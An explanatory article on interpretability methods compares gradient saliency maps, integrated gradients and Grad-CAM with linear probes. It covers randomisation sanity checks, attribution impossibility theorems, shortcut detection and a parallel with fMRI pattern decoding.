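# Do Linear Probes Reveal Information in Neural Networks That Saliency Maps Miss?

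## What do a saliency map and a linear probe measure?

Interpretability researchers use saliency maps and linear probes to study what neural networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. A saliency map scores each part of one input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a sentence, by its estimated influence on the network's output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from the numbers inside the network. The two methods measure different quantities, so whether a probe can recover information that a saliency map misses depends first on what each quantity means.

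### Layers and activations

A network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. A common nonlinear function, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Training sets the weights. The number a unit outputs for a given input is its activation, and a layer's activations together form a vector.

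ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, takes as input a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. Its last block of layers outputs a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 activations at each position, or about 100,000 numbers. The network then turns these activations into one score for each of 1,000 categories.

Language models need an extra step at the start, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes. The model splits text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and maps each token to a vector. Successive layers then mix in information from the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both sports and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the passage. The model converts the final vector into a probability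 for every possible next token. For both images and text, anyone with access to the network can record a vector of activations, h, at any layer.

### From a gradient to a heatmap

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the gradient saliency map for deep image classifiers. They began with a case in which the answer is obvious. Suppose the score for the category "dog" were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image written out as one long list. The size of each weight would then measure how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it, much as a tangent line approximates a curve. The weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

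w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

Each entry of w is the rate at which the dog score changes when one pixel value changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of every entry, kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel and displayed the result as an image. Bright pixels are those where a small change affects the score most. The calculation takes one backward pass, the procedure used in training to compute derivatives, and doesn't need labels showing where the dog is. The maps still contained useful information about location. Boxes drawn from them had a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 object-localisation contest, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object positions.

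The same method works for text with a small change. A token enters the model as a vector, so the gradient has many numbers per token. Researchers usually combine these into one score by taking the length of the gradient vector, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* explains (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and this leads to a known failure. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives x no credit, although the output depends on nothing else. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′, such as an all-black image. It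 averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output and i is the index of an input feature. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in output. For any network that meets mild smoothness conditions, the scores of all the input features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. The scores also depend on the baseline, which the user has to choose. Against a black baseline, a black pixel always receives a score of zero, since xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if its blackness is what identifies the object.

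*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the gradient of the class score at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. That layer outputs a stack of feature maps, small grids that each record where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per feature map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 cells in the older networks VGG and AlexNet, which software enlarges to fit the image. It shows less detail than fine-grained pixel methods but is more specific to the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers only the cat, whereas the pixel methods that Selvaraju and colleagues tested produced nearly identical maps for both animals.

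All such procedures are called attribution methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, lists Grad-CAM and integrated gradients among the few methods that research on convolutional image networks has converged on. It describes attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different outputs, and researchers haven't settled whether to score a token, a phrase or a whole document.

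### Training a linear probe

A probe takes a network's activations as input and need not use the network's output. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the tool for image networks. Language researchers had begun training classifiers on word vectors in much the same way in 2015, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021).

Suppose the question is whether some layer of a language model carries the sentiment of a sentence. The researcher collects sentences with known labels, y = 1 for positive and y = 0 for negative, runs each one through the model and records the activation vector h. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. The probe computes

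p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the sentence is positive. Since p exceeds ½ exactly when w·h + b exceeds zero, the probe compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Geometrically, it measures how far the activation vector extends along the direction w and ignores any component perpendicular to w.

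Training finds the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. This penalty, called cross-entropy, grows as the probe gives a lower probability to the correct label. Alain and Bengio used softmax(Wh + b), which handles many categories by outputting a probability for each. They pointed out that the optimisation problem is convex. Training therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, so a bad score does not come from an unlucky run. They likened probes to thermometers at many points in the network, because a probe takes a reading without altering what it measures.

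A probe's accuracy is informative only on held-out examples, which were not used to train it. When a layer has more activations than there are training sentences, some weighted sum will fit almost any assignment of labels to those sentences, even a random one, so accuracy on the training set means very little. The result also depends on how the examples are split into training and test sets, so *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) averages probe accuracy over ten random splits. Held-out testing guards against memorised examples, but a probe can still learn the task itself in other ways, so researchers also run control tasks with randomly assigned labels.

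Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is misleading when one label is rare. If 95% of the sentences are negative, a probe that always outputs "negative" is 95% accurate but useless. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two positive sentences score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive sentence scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance level is 0.5 no matter how rare the positives are, and the AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

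### Accuracy from layer to layer

Fitting a separate probe at each layer shows how probe error changes with depth. Alain and Bengio did this for a trained ResNet-50, using the 1,000 image categories as the property to predict. At the input, the probe was wrong on 99% of validation images, barely better than the 99.9% expected from random guessing. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, by one percentage point, from the seventh block to the eighth. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel of the image grid into one number, which left 256 numbers per image after the first block and 2,048 after the last. Some of the improvement may therefore come from larger probes rather than the network's processing.

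The curve shows that a weighted sum can extract the category more easily from deeper layers, not that those layers contain more information about it. If Z is computed from Y and Y from X, then Z carries at most as much information about X as Y does. The last layer of ResNet-50 thus holds no more information about the category than the pixels did. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person could not quickly find the lion in it.

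Later work found that accuracy does not always rise steadily with depth. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested each layer's vectors on a range of text tasks. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* examined small GPT-2 language models. Accuracy rose with depth in the two larger versions, approaching 90% in the final layers of the largest, but peaked earlier in a compressed version. The most extensive comparison, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), draws on more than 144,000 probe evaluations in vision and language models. It finds that the choice of component within a layer matters as well as the choice of layer. It also finds that the output of the final layer, where probes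 are usually applied, is largely suboptimal, so a weak result there is poor evidence about the rest of the network.

### Encoded, linearly decodable, used

When people say that a network "has" or "represents" some information, they may mean that the information is encoded, linearly decodable, or used. It is encoded in a layer if some decoder, however complicated, can recover it from the layer's activations. It is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of the activations and a threshold are enough to recover it. It is used if changing it inside the network changes the output.

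A layer with two activations, h₁ and h₂, shows how encoded, linearly decodable and used information differ. Suppose each activation can be positive or negative independently of the other, and the network's output is 3h₁. Whether h₂ is positive is linearly decodable with a threshold at zero, but the network does not use it, because h₂ has no effect on the output. Whether h₁ and h₂ have the same sign is encoded, because their product reveals it, but it is not linearly decodable, because no single threshold on a weighted sum of the two separates the cases. Information that is linearly decodable or used is also encoded, but no other implication holds among the three. For example, a network with the output h₁ × h₂ would use whether the signs agree, even though no linear probe on that layer could decode it.

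Being encoded is a weak condition, because the pixels themselves encode everything the network could extract from a photograph. Linear decodability is a stronger and more informative claim, but Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that it is well defined only for a specific model, layer, property and dataset. Their best example is a language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white from its activations were only 62–75% accurate. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one labelling into the other, so the low accuracy resulted from the researchers' choice of property and was not evidence that the model failed to encode the board.

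### The two tools side by side

| | Saliency map | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One input at a time | A dataset of many inputs |
| Location of the scores | Input space: pixels or tokens | Activation space: the units of one layer |
| Labels | None | One per example, for a named property |
| Quantity | Estimated influence on a chosen output | Recoverability of the property |

A linear probe directly tests whether information can be linearly decoded from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is encoded, since the definition requires only one working decoder. A failed probe doesn't rule out encoding, because a more complicated decoder might succeed. Probes don't test whether the network uses the information. As Belinkov explains, researchers train the probe separately from the network, and the network's original task plays no part in the measurement after they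 extract the activations.

A saliency map gives limited evidence about what information a network uses. It estimates how much the output depends on particular parts of the input, but it does not show which property of those parts matters. A bright patch over a dog's ear means that the dog score is sensitive to those pixels, but the patch would look alike whether the network was responding to ear shape, fur texture or colour. The map also estimates effects from derivatives, while the definition of "used" requires altering information inside the network and observing the result.

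Current practice follows this division fairly closely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends attribution methods for debugging and initial auditing, and probes for establishing that information is present, comparing layers and checking whether a model encodes sensitive attributes. It lists "the model uses P" among the claims that a probe cannot support. A drawback of probing is that it needs labels. A researcher has to think of a property and find examples of it before a probe can detect it, whereas a saliency map may highlight a patch of background that nobody had thought to examine.

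## Why can a saliency map miss what a network encodes?

A saliency map can miss information that a network encodes for three reasons. The output being explained may not depend on that information. The map may show where the information is in the input but not which property of that location matters. Or the map may be inaccurate, so that its scores don't reflect how the output depends on the input. Only the third reason is a fault in the attribution method, so even an accurate map can leave the information out.

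### Information that does not affect the output

A network with two inputs and two hidden units can encode information that no gradient map of its output will show. Let the inputs a and b each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The hidden units compute h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, and the output is h₁ + h₂ = 2a.

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
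| +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

A small increase in b raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount, so the output doesn't change. The output's gradient with respect to b is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 for every input. Integrated gradients also gives b a score of zero, because it averages the gradient along a path where the gradient is always zero. A linear probe on the hidden layer still recovers b exactly, because (h₁ − h₂)/2 = b.

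The probe needs both units to do this. b is +1 when h₁ is 2 and −1 when h₁ is −2. But h₁ is 0 in half of all cases, and then b could be either, so the best guess from h₁ alone is right 75% of the time. The same holds for h₂. This is a mild case of a distributed code, in which several units together carry information that each one alone carries weakly or not at all.

A saliency map computed at the hidden layer instead of the inputs still misses b. The gradient of the output with respect to (h₁, h₂) is (1, 1) in every row of the table, whatever the value of b. The output depends only on the activation vector's component along (1, 1), and changing b moves the vector along (1, −1), which is perpendicular.

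The map correctly assigns zero to b, because this output does not depend on b. If b were a patient's sex and the output a diagnosis, a hospital could rely on the map to check whether sex affects the diagnosis. But if the hospital planned to publish the hidden activations, it would need the probe, because anyone could use them to work out each patient's sex. The map also applies to only one output. If the network had a second output, h₁ − h₂ = 2b, a map for that output would attribute it entirely to b, even though the hidden layer would be the same.

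### A location without a property

When the output depends on some information, a saliency map can show where that information is in the input, but several properties may share that location. For example, given a patch of two pixels, p₁ and p₂, one network might output p₁ + p₂, the brightness of the patch, while another outputs p₁ − p₂, which is large in magnitude where the patch contains an edge. Their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Simonyan and colleagues displayed the absolute values of gradients, and under that convention both networks produce the same map, which gives the two pixels equal values.

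Keeping the signs separates brightness from edges, but different networks can still have the same gradient. A third network might output the product p₁ × p₂, which is positive when the two values have the same sign (software often rescales pixels so that they can be negative). At p₁ = p₂ = 1, its gradient is (1, 1), the same as the brightness network's. A gradient is only the slope of a function at one point, and many functions share that slope. This is why a bright patch over a dog's ear doesn't show whether shape, texture or colour matters. A researcher who has labels for each property can train a separate probe for each one.

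Some properties of an image have no particular location. If a network responded to the average brightness of a 224 × 224 image, the derivative would be 1/50,176 at every pixel and the map would be a uniform grey. Blur is harder to recognise from a map. A simple measure of sharpness, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, has a gradient that is zero in flat regions and large along edges. The map of a network that responded only to sharpness would therefore trace the outlines of objects, and a viewer could easily mistake it for the map of a network that recognises shapes.

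Networks do pick up properties of this kind. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner used to take the X-ray. If the scanner type affects the contrast or graininess of the whole image, no region of the heatmap corresponds to the scanner type.

### Randomisation tests

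It is hard to check whether a saliency map is accurate because nobody knows what the correct map for a trained network is. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by destroying what a network had learned and seeing whether its maps changed. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned, even if it looks convincing.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" mainly tests saliency methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until no trained weights remain. For Inception v3, an image classifier, this took 17 steps. At each step, the paper compares the new map with the original using rank correlation, which measures how closely the two maps agree on the order of the pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look.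 Randomising single layers while leaving the others intact gave similar results.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the researchers randomised the weights. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was randomised. It computes an ordinary gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed.

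The outline of a bird remained visible in integrated gradients maps after several blocks of the network were randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same early drop for integrated gradients on an Inception model. It also reports that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified during backpropagation is sensitive to randomisation.

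A second test randomises the labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of them. The network could only memorise these labels, so its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those for a network trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation, however, still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit. Integrated gradients changed sign in places, but the digit remained clearly recognisable, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

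Multiplication by the input is one reason a saliency map can look sensible without reflecting anything the network learned. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels a score of zero, so even a random gradient produces a digit-shaped map when the image is a white digit on black.

The other mechanism is convolution. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighbouring filter outputs are positive. In a uniform region the same outputs are positive everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. The gradient map therefore shows the edges of the image even when the filter is random. The researchers also compared several saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses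 no trained network, and found them strikingly similar.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Later papers accept that a good map should depend on the network but dispute whether these tests measure that dependence well. The earliest dispute was about the signs of the scores. *A Note about* (2018), a reply to a preliminary version of the work, lists the sum of the integrated-gradients scores beneath each map as the network becomes random. That sum approximates the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the black baseline, so the scores change with the network even where the maps look alike. The result for integrated gradients therefore depends on whether one keeps the signs of the scores, which carry part of their meaning.

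Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images biased the results. A standard handwritten-digit image contains only a digit. The correct map for a trained network covers the digit, and so does the correct map for an untrained network that responds to pen strokes. The two maps can therefore match even if the attribution method is perfectly sensitive to the network.

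They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of an untrained network. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit image, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object in each case. The untrained networks' maps looked clearly different.

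Yona and Greenfeld support this mainly with example maps rather than similarity scores, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether. However, most photographs that people want explained resemble the original test images, which show one centred object, and on those a user still cannot tell from guided backpropagation whether the network has learned anything.

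*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from two ways of ranking attribution methods that disagree. In an occlusion test, the researcher blurs the regions a map scores highest and measures how much the prediction changes. Guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and integrated gradients on this test, but worse than both on the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two flaws in the randomisation test.

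One flaw is that noise earns a good score. For a patch of two maps A and B, the SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that scattered random dots over the image would pass with distinction. Gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may be part of the reason that gradient maps did so well.

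The other flaw is that randomising the top of a network leaves the bottom intact. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the image, the layers above can't either, whether their weights are learned or random. An accurate map must therefore give that part a low score both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised the later layers of VGG-16 and found that areas such as a lake surface and grass remained irrelevant, while the outline of a fish remained relevant. In ResNet-34, which has connections that copy activations past each layer, the output scores stayed correlated with the originals after they randomised a layer, so an accurate map should also stay partly the same.

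A map that fails the test therefore deserves investigation, but passing is only weak evidence that a map is accurate. Researchers still use the test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to maps from its own image classifier and takes the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the model really uses the highlighted regions. Low similarity alone can't support that conclusion, given the result on noise.

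### Retrained networks and planted lesions

Saliency maps also vary with random choices made in training. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of the classifier ResNet18 that differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training data. All reached a validation accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, they averaged the 30 gradient maps and divided the size of that average by the size of the variation around it. The mean ratio was 0.59, so the variation was about 70% larger than the average. For one photograph of a golf ball, the areas highlighted by individual networks barely overlapped with the average map. Maps from integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and several other methods also varied enough between networks to suggest different explanations.

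Two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so their maps might differ even if each describes its own network correctly. One network's map is therefore a poor guide to which features of the data predict the label. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging over tens of separately trained networks to find those features.

Researchers can check saliency maps more directly by planting the evidence themselves. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, drew two small circular lesions on half of their images, so they knew what a good heatmap should show. They trained networks to detect the lesions against a background of either synthetic noise or a slice from a brain scan. Average accuracy was 98% on the noise backgrounds and 94% on the scans.

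The plain gradient did relatively well on both backgrounds, while guided backpropagation and two other methods largely reproduced the background. The lesions were identical in both sets of images, yet the quality of the maps changed with the background. Some methods, including the gradient, also highlighted lesions in images that had none. The network had clearly learned to detect the lesions, so any failure to show them came from the attribution method.

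### Impossibility theorems for attribution

Some attribution methods can fail for mathematical reasons that better engineering will not fix. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that uses a formula from game theory to divide the change in output among the features.

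With a single feature, completeness alone is enough to show the problem. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 2, and consider three models:

- f(x) = x/2, which rises steadily and is still rising at x = 2
- g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises to 1 at x = 1 and is flat afterwards
- k(x), which equals 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x beyond it, so that it is falling at x = 2

All three functions output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so a complete method must give x a score of 1 in every case. But a small increase in x raises the output of f, leaves the output of g unchanged and lowers the output of k. Integrated gradients gives x a score of 1 on g, where a plain gradient gives 0, because it includes how the output changes between the baseline and the input. For the same reason, its score doesn't show how the output responds to small changes near the input.

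The main theorem generalises this to inputs with any number of features. A user picks one feature of one input and wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows nearby, for instance whether its output rises or falls with the feature. The user sees only the attribution scores and applies some decision rule to them. Let the rule's specificity be its lowest probability of a correct verdict over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity the same for the second. For every possible rule,

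specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip has a specificity and sensitivity of ½ each, which sum to 1. No rule that uses only the scores can guarantee a higher sum.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that interests the user, as an all-black baseline usually does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as reasonably large ReLU networks can. The proof depends on being able to keep a model's behaviour near the input fixed while changing its behaviour far away to give the attribution score any value.

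The guarantee covers the worst case over all possible models, but training might rarely produce such cases. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature, then checked by changing the feature and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

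The theorem does not apply to plain gradients. In a small enough neighbourhood a gradient test is perfectly reliable, because a derivative measures the effect of very small changes. A user can test larger changes by making them and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for models whose output cannot change too steeply, roughly 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The theorem concerns the network's output, not what its hidden layers encode, so it weakens the case for saliency maps even as a way to learn which inputs affect the output. A score of zero for a feature does not prove that the network ignores it.

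### Searching for an unknown shortcut

People often use saliency maps to find out whether a network relies on something it shouldn't. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested this use by training networks with known defects. In a set of hand X-rays labelled by bone age, for example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image from the youngest age group, so that the tag alone revealed the label. They did the same with a striped pattern and with a blurred background, and repeated the experiment on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

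They counted a network as defective only if adding the signal to a clean image switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal only if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then compared maps by SSIM, treating 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The scores below are for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. The ideal map highlights only the tag, and SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image.

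| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Defective and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the maps highlight the tag in images that contain it, which helps a user who already suspects the tag. The second row makes this much less useful, because the maps also highlight the tag, only somewhat less, when the network does not use it. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map matched the ideal map better (0.76) than the defective network's did (0.71).

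The third row covers a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only ordinary images. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same maps for both networks. The other methods give different maps, but the user has no normal network for comparison, and Woerl and colleagues found that retraining a network is enough to change its maps. Nothing in a map of an untagged image points to a tag. The methods also did not reliably reveal the blurred-background defect, even when the researchers knew what to look for. This failure is more serious than missing a property of the whole image would be, because the blur covered only part of the image and so had a location that a map could show.

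Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a defective network a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned about possible shortcuts. Participants who saw no explanation gave a median of 4. The maps made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group with a median of 2 had been warned and used TCAV, a method that tests whether the output depends on a concept the user has defined. Like a probe, TCAV can't help a user who hasn't thought to test for the hospital tag.

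### Why large weights need not mark information

Even when every derivative is exact, a map of weights or gradients can highlight an input that carries no information about the property of interest. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) made this point in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, with an example that takes only a few lines. Let s be a signal and d a disturbance, independent of each other, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. There are two measurements:

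x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The decoder with weights (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. Its two weights are equal in size, even though x₂ contains only the disturbance and is independent of s. The decoder uses x₂ only to subtract the disturbance from x₁. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor.

The correction is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. The variance of x₁ is 1 + 1 = 2, the variance of x₂ is 1, and their covariance is 1, because they share d. So

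(2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

The general formula also divides by the variance of the decoder's output, which is 1 here. Each entry of the result is the covariance between one measurement and the decoder's output. The weights describe how to combine the measurements to extract s, while the corrected values describe how strongly s shows up in each measurement. In this example, only x₁ contains s.

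The gradient of a linear decoder is its weight vector, so a saliency map of this decoder would show x₁ and x₂ as equally bright. The map would be accurate, because changing x₂ does change the output. It would mislead only someone who read it as a map of where the signal is. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also attributes part of the output to the disturbance. Its scores are x₁ and −x₂, which add up to s, as completeness requires.

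The weights of a linear probe have the same ambiguity, with activations in place of measurements. A unit may have a large weight because it helps cancel noise in other units, and a unit that carries the property may have a weight of zero if another unit carries a copy of it. When x₁ and x₂ both equal s, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all decode s perfectly, and which one the probe learns depends on details of training. The covariance correction gives (1, 1) for all three. In the earlier network with inputs a and b, the hidden units are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 2, so correcting the probe's weights for b, (½, −½), gives (1, −1). In this case, the weights and the corrected values both show that each unit carries b.

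The corrected values also have a limit, because they treat each measurement separately. A measurement can be uninformative by itself and still add information in combination with another. For example, the corrected values give x₂ a zero, but nobody could recover s exactly without it. The correlation between x₁ alone and s is only 0.71.

An accurate decoder can still produce a misleading map. In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) trained linear models and deep networks to identify which task a person was performing. They used data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood-oxygen changes as an indirect sign of neural activity. They also built artificial brain images in which they knew exactly which regions distinguished the classes. On both kinds of data, decoders with similar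 accuracy produced maps of widely varying quality. They note that a large weight for one class is not very informative if the decoder gives the same location a large weight for another class. Training the decoders on images with small, deliberately disruptive changes improved the maps.

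## What did brain imaging gain by decoding patterns?

Around 2001, brain-imaging researchers began to adopt pattern decoding, a change that resembles the move from saliency maps to linear probes. Until then, most fMRI studies tested each small piece of the brain separately and coloured in the pieces that responded more to one condition than to another. Pattern decoding instead predicts the condition from many pieces at once, much as a linear probe predicts a property from a layer's activations. It recovered information that the earlier maps had not shown, but it also started long arguments about where that information came from.

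### The activation map

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into voxels, typically blocks 2 to 3 mm on a side, and takes a reading from each one every couple of seconds. A 3 × 3 mm voxel in the primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex first processes visual input, contains about 40,000 neurons, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016). Each reading therefore pools a very large number of neurons.

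Suppose a person in the scanner sees faces in some blocks of time and houses in others. For each voxel, the researcher fits the equation

y(t) = β_F F(t) + β_H H(t) + c + noise

Here y(t) is the voxel's signal at time t, c is its baseline, and F(t) and H(t) are the expected rise and fall of blood oxygen during the face and house blocks. The difference β_F − β_H measures how much more the voxel responds to faces than to houses. The researcher divides this difference by its standard error to get a t statistic, then makes an activation map by colouring every voxel whose t statistic passes a threshold. The analysis is univariate because the fit for one voxel ignores all the others. To reduce noise, researchers often blur the images slightly or average all the voxels in a region.

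Researchers used maps of this kind to find the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds more to faces than to other objects, and a nearby area that responds more to places. These successes encouraged them to interpret the maps as showing that a region represents whatever makes it respond most.

### Two voxels with shared noise

A small example shows what testing voxels one at a time can miss. Let s be +0.5 when the person sees a face and −0.5 when the person sees a house, and let two voxels respond as follows:

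x₁ = n + s + e₁ and x₂ = n − s + e₂

The term n is noise that both voxels share, for instance from breathing or head movement, and has a standard deviation of 3. The terms e₁ and e₂ are noise that affects only one voxel each, and both have a standard deviation of 0.3. All three terms are normally distributed with a mean of zero.

The total noise in voxel 1 has a standard deviation of √(3² + 0.3²) = 3.01, which is six times the size of s. A threshold at zero classifies the picture correctly with probability Φ(0.5/3.01) = 0.57, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Voxel 2 does equally well. But subtracting one voxel from the other removes the shared noise:

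x₁ − x₂ = 2s + e₁ − e₂

This difference is centred on +1 for faces and −1 for houses, and its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.3 × √2 = 0.42, so a threshold at zero is now right 99% of the time. The average of the two voxels is n + (e₁ + e₂)/2, which doesn't contain s.

A univariate test could still find the effect in voxel 1 with enough data, because that voxel's mean response is higher by 1 for faces. The test would need about 140 trials of each kind for an 80% chance of reaching the usual 5% significance level. If a researcher averaged the two voxels first, the test could not find the effect with any amount of data.

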